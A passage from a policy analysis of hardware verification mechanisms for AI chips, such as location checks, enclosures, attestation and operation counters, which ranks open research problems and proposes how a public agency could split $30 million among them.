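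Ansari would fund the research before legislating. He warns that laws requiring immature technology are unenforceable and damage the regulator's credibility. CNAS also cautions that rushed designs may force a choice between security and usability. Shao (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act's ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement mechanisms could harm the American chip industry without achieving the Act's security aims.

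Much of this dispute disappears when the mechanisms are considered separately. Ansari's warning is about technology that still needs basic research, and he rates software location checks as near-term. CNAS wants country-level location checks immediately and more research for higher-stakes uses. Tamper-responsive enclosures are different because no standard specifies what a company should build.

People still disagree about whether a weak mandate leads to better technology or protects weak technology from competition. Nvidia extended its location software under political pressure, which favours the first view, but nobody has tested that software independently. A good rule would therefore require a result, such as detecting a given share of diverted chips in a hostile trial, and raise that requirement as methods improve. Export licences can add an incentive. CNAS suggests that chips with secure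 location checks could get a presumption of approval for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, while chips without them would face a presumption of denial.

### A ranking

The order below applies the four-part funding test to the main open problems. The entries are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Problem, in overall order | No adequate buyer | Others can use the result | Needs independence | In time | Rank on a short view | Rank on a long view |
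|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent attacks and public benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Field trial of location checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| 3. Repeatable checks on training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Add-on processor and enclosure | Mostly | If the design is open | Yes | Partly | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Proofs of boot and attestation firmware | Partly | If the code is open | Partly | Partly | 6 | 4 |
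| 6. Attestation of mixed clusters | No | Yes, through standards | Partly | Yes | 4 | 8 |
| 7. Detection of malicious circuits | Partly | Partly | Yes | Doubtful | 7 | 5 |
| 8. Operation counters in new AI chips | Yes | Only with a chipmaker's help | Yes | Doubtful | 8 | 6 |

If AI systems take over most AI research within a few years, funders should prefer firmware, software and tests of hardware already in use. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, according to IFP. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, projects in a simple forecast that over 99 per cent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. A new AI chip would arrive too late for the first date and barely in time for the second. If governments reached an agreement before the technology was ready, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

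On a longer timeline, new hardware has time to spread. IFP notes that automation may only keep progress at its present rate, and that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Enclosures and firmware proofs then become higher priorities because their benefits can last through several generations of chips. The location trial becomes less of a priority, since industry and regulators would probably settle the urgent question it addresses anyway if they had more time.

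Independent attack testing comes first on both views because every other project needs it. It is useful against thieves, smugglers and treaty cheats, and it can stop a funder from spending years on a device that does not work. Mixed-cluster attestation is important but ranks lower because large customers want it and vendors are already extending their products.

Public money should go to operation counters last, although Ansari lists them among his research priorities. They need a chipmaker's cooperation and several years of deployment. He also gives two reasons their value may fall. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training, and a model can gain further capability by using more computation when it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. Research on repeatable checks should therefore cover models in use as well as training runs.

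A public agency with $30 million could spend $6 million on attacks, $3 million on the location trial, $5 million on checks on training, $12 million on the add-on device and $4 million on firmware proofs. The device gets the most because hardware is expensive. Even $12 million would probably bring it only to TRL 4 or 5, rather than IFP's target of 5–6. The agency should hold back half of that money until outsiders have attacked an early version. If they can open the hundredth copy for $500, the remaining $6 million would be better spent on seals and cameras.
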